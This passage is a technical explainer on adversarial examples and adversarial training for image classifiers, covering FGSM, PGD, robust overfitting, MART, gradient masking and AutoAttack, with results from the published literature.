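# Training neural networks to resist small adversarial perturbations, and the limits of that training

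## Small perturbations and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a trained neural network get it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts a person can hardly see, and the network then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many ways of training networks to withstand such changes. How well any of them performs in a test depends on which changes the attacker may make and how hard the tester searches for a damaging one.

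### Logits, loss and the input gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). For every class i it computes a score f_i(x), the logit, and its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

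The loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose correct class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, which is close to zero when the correct class gets a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.67. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

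Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, written θ, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇_x L(θ, x, y). This gradient has one entry for each pixel value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes this gradient too.

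Most of the experiments on classifiers use four collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*), each 28×28 pixels in grey (Idiap, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images in ten classes, each 32×32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so one image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images, divided among 100 classes (TIB, *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100*, 2024). ImageNet is a far larger collection of full-size photographs, and its usual benchmark version has 1,000 classes.

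### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length such that the network classifies x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. This method found adversarial examples for every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. In one set of barely altered pictures, AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, classified every picture as an ostrich.

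The altered images often fooled other networks too, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on entirely separate data. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% across the pairs of small MNIST networks compared. Random noise caused far fewer errors. One MNIST network with two hidden layers fell to zero accuracy under adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused only 5% errors. Testing with noisy images would therefore have missed the problem almost completely.

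### What the attacker may do

A claim of resistance needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, which changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use this three-part breakdown in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and argue that nobody can falsify a claim about a defence without a threat model.

An attacker may seek any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier, so resistance to them is a stronger result.

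As for capabilities, nearly all of the work on image classifiers caps the size of the change. Write δ for the change, a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the image. The attacker has to keep a norm of δ at or below a perturbation budget ε, and three norms are common:

- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign;
- the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length √(Σ δ_i²);
- the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries Σ |δ_i|.

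The set of all changes within the budget is the norm ball. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ℓ∞ budgets are given as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets every value rise or fall by up to 4 units, about 1.6% of the brightness range, independently of its neighbours. Under 8/255, about 3.1% of the range, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers leave out the division and write ε = 8.

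Budgets in different norms allow different kinds of changes to an image. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 budget allows 2,000 brightness units of change in total, enough to take seven of an image's 3,072 values from black to full brightness. The ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each value to 4 units but lets the attacker change all of them, for a total of up to 12,288 units. The paper's MNIST budgets were much looser (0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, with pixels on a 0-to-1 scale). MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the digits after large changes in grey level.

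Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and hence compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot, and at best can submit images and see the predicted labels, sometimes with probabilities and often with a limit on the number of queries. A black-box attacker may also train a substitute network and attack that, producing images that may also fool the original. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. They also point out that resistance to white-box attackers implies resistance to black-box ones, but not the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common test setting because it permits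 the strongest attacks.

Results are not comparable if any part of the threat model differs. For an image classifier, 50% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 is a different result from 50% at 8/255. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and other embodied systems, makes the same point about the success rates of those attacks.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs no deep network. Take a linear score over a CIFAR-10 image,

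s = Σ_i w_i x_i, with 3,072 inputs and every weight w_i equal to +0.01 or −0.01.

Adding δ to the image moves the score by Σ_i w_i δ_i. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, the attacker does best by pushing every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, δ_i = ε · sign(w_i). All the terms are then positive and the score rises by

ε × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each δ_i. The entries are exactly as large as before, but about half the terms push the score up and half push it down. What remains has an average of zero and a typical size (its standard deviation) of

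ε × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

The chosen change shifts s about 55 times as much as the random one. If s is the gap between two logits, a shift of 0.96 reverses any decision whose lead was smaller, while a shift of 0.017 hardly ever changes the decision. The effect of the chosen change grows with the number of inputs n, and that of the random change only with √n, so the ratio between them increases with image size. It is 388 for colour images of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks.

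The arithmetic is exact for linear scores. Deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues had to assume that they behave nearly linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, tested that assumption by tracing where a network switches from one linear piece to the next, and found considerably more switching along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This is evidence that linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples, but a coordinated change to thousands of inputs can still affect a network's output in ways that noise of the same size cannot.

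### Two attacks

The linear picture suggests an attack that takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, ∇_x L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and ε the ℓ∞ budget. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

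FGSM looks at the gradient only once, at the original image. If the loss bends within the budget, the direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks again after each small step. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) ).

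The image after t steps is x^t, and α is the step size, smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which returns the result to the nearest allowed image. In the ℓ∞ case this is just clipping. With a budget of 8/255, if a value began at 120 and a step has taken it to 130, the projection puts it back to 128; it also keeps all values within the valid brightness range. The starting point x^0 is usually a random point inside the ball, and a thorough tester runs the attack from several starting points and keeps the most damaging result. (Despite its name the attack climbs. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

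The same scheme works for the other norms with a different step. Let g be the gradient. Tramèr and Boneh give the steepest direction as sign(g) for ℓ∞ and as g divided by its length for ℓ2. For ℓ1, the steepest step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry, so plain ℓ1 PGD is very slow.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change in the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that finding it exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This offers some reassurance, but there could still be much worse points that PGD does not reach by following gradients.

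### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The ideal measure would be the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within that budget. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on this share, because an image classified correctly under PGD may still be misclassified under a stronger attack. Stronger attacks lower the bound, so many later papers report results under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

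A network with ordinary training can have high clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh measured 95.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for such a network, and 0.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, then tested it in several ways at 8/255. Every row below uses the same weights.

| Test of the same network | Accuracy |
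|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

An attacker who has the defended network's weights and runs 20 steps of PGD can make it misclassify more than half the images. Someone who tested the defence only with adversarial images made on an ordinary network would wrongly conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

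### The norm ball and the human eye

The discussion above assumes that a change inside the ball leaves the picture looking the same to a person. A small norm ball is a convenient approximation of that condition, but a person can notice some changes inside the ball and miss some outside it.

Some changes that people barely notice lie far outside the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which is subtle to a viewer but large in any of these norms for most images. Conversely, a ball can contain changes that alter what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by hand within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 and asked people to label the results.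 People saw a different digit in 88% of cases, and in 26% when the limit was 0.3, which is commonly used on MNIST. The researchers also tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change up to 0.4 could alter its prediction. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it kept giving the original label, as the proof required, and that label was now wrong.

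Choosing a better distance won't easily fix this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks pictures in line with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task. They measured the damage on MNIST, though, where budgets are very large. They expect the same conflict on harder datasets but say it is not yet visible there, because nobody could train networks to resist changes that large. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the possibility that the ball contains a different object is much less of a worry than the unnoticeable changes outside the ball.

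Gilmer and colleagues raise a more practical objection. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Carlini and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, concede that norm-bounded attacks are a very limited model of real threats. They defend the model because it is precise enough to test, and argue that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. If they are right, low robust accuracy is a bad sign for almost any use, but high robust accuracy only shows resistance to changes within the ball in which it was measured.

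## Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the trainer uses the current network to attack each batch of images before each update, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues introduced the version in general use, which uses PGD as the attack.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

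min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. The attacker chooses δ after the trainer has fixed θ, so the objective describes a white-box attack.

A low value of ρ would be a strong result. If the highest loss on an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every allowed change, so none of them can cause a misclassification. But adversarial training uses the loss that PGD reaches, which may be lower than the true maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

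### One training step

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one update goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, typically 128.
2. For each image, draw a random starting change δ, with every entry between −8/255 and 8/255.
3. Take k PGD steps from there, using the network's current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the final x + δ, take its gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

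Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01. They ran PGD from only one starting point per image, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch (one pass through the training set).

Step 4 treats δ as a constant. Different weights would have led PGD to a different δ, but the weight gradient ignores this.

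### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives conditions under which ignoring it does no harm. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) on one image, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and is continuous, and that a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

At the current weights, the worst-case loss has the same gradient as the loss at the worst perturbation, δ*. The trainer can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual.

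These conditions don't hold in practice. Most networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink at zero, so the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues disregard this because training almost never lands on a kink. PGD also finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest point in the ball. They argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which PGD's point is the highest, so the update at least makes progress against that adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its results.

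Ties, in which several changes to an input attain the maximum loss, cause a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated in a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of these changes lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate (the number that scales each update).

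This can happen with just two weights. Suppose changes A and B both attain the worst loss, and the weight gradients there are (2, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B. A small step of size η against A's gradient moves the weights by (−2η, −η). The loss under A falls by 5η, but the loss under B rises by η. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises. Moving the weights by (0, −η) would have lowered both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to using a single adversarial example per input.

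Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that uses several adversarial examples of the same image. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and more steadily than with PGD. But they also report that PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, the usual kind, and that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the standard PGD update is therefore mostly experimental. The loss on attacked training images falls steadily, and the finished networks resist attacks that defeat ordinary ones.

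### What the attack costs

An ordinary update needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass, so an update with k steps needs k + 1 of each.

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 391 batches of 128 per epoch, or 78,200 updates in 200 epochs. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per update. Adversarial training takes 625,600 such pairs with k = 7 attack steps and 860,200 with k = 10. The actual increase in computation is a little less than proportional to these counts, because the attack's backward passes can skip the weight gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) puts the overall computation at an order of magnitude more than ordinary training.

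Using a single FGSM step would only double the computation, but it is a poor substitute for perturbations of this size. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images and 90.3% of clean ones, but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. FGSM produces a narrow range of changes, and the network had fitted only those. Training with one or a few steps can work, but only with extra precautions.

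### Choosing the attack

The objective leaves many settings open, and these alone can change robust accuracy by about eight percentage points. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, listed the Mądry network at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a network of the same type and size on the same objective and reached 86.07% and 52.19%. Both robust scores are now well below those of the leaderboard's best entries, which exceed 73%.

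The usual attack now takes ten steps of 2/255. The ball is 16/255 wide in each pixel value, so ten steps can carry a value from one side to the other, while seven reach only 14/255. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found no significant gain from using more than ten steps. They warn that using fewer than seven often produces gradient masking, in which following the network's gradients fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Papers from 2025 use the same setting, including *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* and *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*.

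The loss that PGD maximizes during training also affects robustness. Gowal and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the resulting network was slightly more accurate than the one trained with cross-entropy, at 54.72% against 53.87%. Under a much stronger suite of attacks, its accuracy fell to 48.79%, two points below the cross-entropy network.

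Trainers can also attack only part of each batch. Mądry and colleagues attacked every image. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses adversarial examples for half of each batch by default, which minimises the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss. This gives clean accuracy more weight than the min-max objective does, and it halves the computation needed for the attack. TRADES, a widely used variant, balances clean and robust accuracy with a separate term in the loss.

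### Choosing the other settings

Pang and colleagues found that the settings used in 21 adversarial training methods were highly inconsistent, even for identical networks. They then varied one setting at a time on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. These are some of their results for ResNet-18, a fairly small network.

| Change to the default recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD with 10 steps | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
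|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Stop PGD soon after it fools the network | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Soften the labels (label smoothing of 0.2) | 82.7% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| Batch normalisation in test mode during the attack | 83.5% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Adam optimiser in place of stochastic gradient descent | 83.2% | 48.9% | 44.0% |

Stopping PGD early raises clean accuracy by four points and lowers robust accuracy by one point, as measured with the ten-step attack. The loss in robust accuracy is twice as large when measured with AutoAttack. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since robust accuracy varied by about ±0.23 points when Gowal and colleagues trained one network ten times with identical settings.

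Weight decay had the largest effect. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, in proportion to the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the weights would shrink by about 2% per epoch if nothing else changed them. On WRN-34-10, a network with 34 layers and ten times the usual width, Pang and colleagues measured AutoAttack accuracies of 46.43% with a decay of 0.0001, 48.72% with 0.0002 and 52.19% with 0.0005. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, so anyone tuning on clean images would have missed the effect. Nine of the 21 methods used 0.0002, the value from Mądry and colleagues. Some of the gains that later papers credited to new methods may have come from a better weight decay.

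Smooth activation functions matter less. Softplus and SiLU resemble ReLU without the kink, and researchers hoped their smoother gradients would help PGD find harder examples during training. Softplus raised the accuracy of WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack by half a percentage point. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.8 points with SiLU but found that other smooth functions did not reliably help, and they still consider ReLU a good choice.

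Weight averaging costs almost nothing. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after every update sets

θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ,

with τ slightly below 1. Training continues from θ, but the finished network uses θ′. In their best models Gowal and colleagues set τ to 0.995 for every 1,024 images, which averages over roughly the last four epochs of CIFAR-10. In their controlled comparison, averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy, about as much as switching to TRADES.

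The standard learning rate schedule starts at 0.1 and divides the rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* uses this schedule for its main comparisons and a 110-epoch schedule elsewhere. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training* lowers the rate smoothly along a cosine curve. With either schedule, the network from the last epoch may not be the best one.

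### Robust overfitting

Training for longer seldom hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does considerable harm in adversarial training. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. All robust accuracies are measured under PGD. SVHN, in the table below, is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

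| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but showed the same decline. Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and they reached a lower peak robust accuracy.

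To see the problem, the trainer has to attack a validation set, images kept out of training, and plot robust accuracy after every epoch. The training curve keeps improving while the validation curve peaks and then falls. Clean validation accuracy may not reveal this decline. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images on which a network resisted attacks at its best epoch but not at its last. The final network still classified most of the unperturbed images correctly, but its accuracy on them collapsed as the perturbation budget grew.

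*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found severe overfitting at the larger budgets but only mild overfitting at 2/255.

There is no agreed explanation for the decline. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several accounts, including ones based on training dynamics and on how complex a function the network must represent. Some recent findings point to memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* argues that the network learns the useful features but also memorises noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports that networks become highly confident on the clean and attacked versions of the same training image at the same time. This is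 consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove that memorisation causes the decline.

### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images as their validation set. The checkpoint they selected had 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint in the run. With 1,000 images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect an eight-point decline. Attacking these images once per epoch adds about 2% to the computation used for training.

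None of the other usual remedies for overfitting, used alone, did better than early stopping. Training to the end with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost every recent improvement on plain PGD training. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because TRADES kept a lead of about one point over plain PGD training when Gowal and colleagues applied early stopping to both and tested them with stronger attacks.

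Weight averaging makes it easier to choose a checkpoint. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the averaged weights stayed near their peak performance for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary weights peaked briefly after a cut in the learning rate.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the training step itself. It attacks the weights as well as the images:

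min_θ max_v E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

Here v is a small change to the weights, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. After PGD has produced the attacked batch, the trainer adds a v that raises the loss on that batch, computes the weight gradient at that point, then removes v and applies the gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose robust loss stays low when they shift a little, on the theory that weights in such flat regions work better on new images. With ten PGD steps, adding v raises the number of paired forward and backward passes per update from 11 to 12.

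RobustBench lists a WRN-34-10 trained in this way, without extra data, at 85.36% clean and 56.17% robust accuracy. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the best plain PGD training of the same network reached 86.42% and 53.01%. The two runs also differ in other settings, so the weight perturbation may not account for the whole three-point gap in robust accuracy.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the training objective is flawed because it has attacker and trainer compete over the same loss. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tests BETA, a method that separates the attacker's problem from the trainer's. A ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD overfitted as usual, but with BETA the last checkpoint was about as good as the best. BETA's best checkpoint was only about as good as those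 of the standard methods, so its benefit is mainly that it removes the need to choose when to stop training.

### MART and what remains of its gain

Plain adversarial training gives every image the same weight. MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, puts more weight on images that the network gets wrong even before an attack. Its loss for one image has the form

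B(x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

The first term, B, is cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the network gives the clean and attacked images the same class probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives this divergence more weight when the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class of the clean image. If that probability is 0.9, the factor is 0.1. If it is 0.2, the factor is 0.8, so a divergence of the same size counts eight times as much. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the second term.

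Weak attacks can overstate MART's robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART and extra unlabelled images. Its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD, but 60.63% under their stronger suite of attacks. They attribute such drops to moderate gradient masking. They advise using strong attacks on the validation set too, because a weak one can lead to keeping the wrong checkpoint.

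On a smaller network, WRN-28-10, MART without extra data had 51.93% robust accuracy under the strong suite, against 50.80% for plain adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 80.51% against 84.85%. With extra data, MART was slightly behind on both measures. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255 gave plain adversarial training a robust accuracy of 51.81% at the original test budget and a clean accuracy of 83.60%. This matched MART's robust accuracy to within the variation between runs, but lost less clean accuracy and didn't need MART's reweighting.

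## Checking a trained network by attack and by proof

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, sometimes a very loose one, because they can miss damaging changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 networks from recent papers on defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Poorly tuned attacks explain some of these differences, and gradient masking explains others.

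### How gradient masking inflates robust accuracy

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero almost everywhere. PGD does not move a value whose gradient is zero, so the attack never leaves its random starting point. The attack therefore only adds a little random noise, and the tester will report a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy. An attacker who pushes values over the rounding thresholds can still fool the network.

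*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this, and a remedy for each.

- The gradient is missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, the identity function will do, since the rounded image is close to the original. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
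- The defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed from one draw is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- The defence runs an image through a long loop of computation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

They tried these remedies on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the other two was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the attacks did not invalidate its claims.

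Masking can also arise unintentionally during training, for instance when the training attack takes too few steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, reports that even TRADES masks gradients at some settings of the batch size, the learning rate and its weighting parameter. It also describes a challenge to earlier tests of diffusion purification, a defence that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it. Those tests overstated robustness, partly because they computed faulty gradients through the random cleaning process.

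### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of test result that should make a tester suspicious, because none of them would occur if the gradient attack were working.

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack. The many-step attack can reach everything that one step can, so it has probably got stuck.
- An attack without gradients does more damage than one with gradients. A white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well.
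- Robust accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. With pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier must give all these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on only one image in ten.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The suggested check is to try 100,000 or more random points inside the ball.
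- A much larger budget hardly lowers robust accuracy.

Plotting robust accuracy against the budget is an easy way to check for the third and fifth signs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a generative classifier whose original published tests had shown the third sign, since attacks with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST did not reduce its accuracy to zero.

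The absence of all five signs proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still came to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

### AutoAttack's four parts

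Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to have no settings for a tester to choose, so that poor choices couldn't weaken the test. It runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on images that no earlier attack caused the network to misclassify. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, using cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget, which let it explore the whole ball, and checks its progress at fixed points during 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. This identifies networks that looked robust only because the original tester chose a poor step size.

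An attack that uses cross-entropy can fail at any step size if the network's logits are very large. In the earlier example, the logits were 2, 1 and 0, the first class was correct and the loss was 0.41. If every logit is multiplied by 1,000, the network makes the same decisions, but the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein found a network of this kind among published defences. Almost every gradient entry vanished on its original logits, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

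The second attack is therefore APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( f_y − max_(i≠y) f_i ) / ( f_(1) − f_(3) )

Here f_y is the logit of the correct class, and f_(1) and f_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

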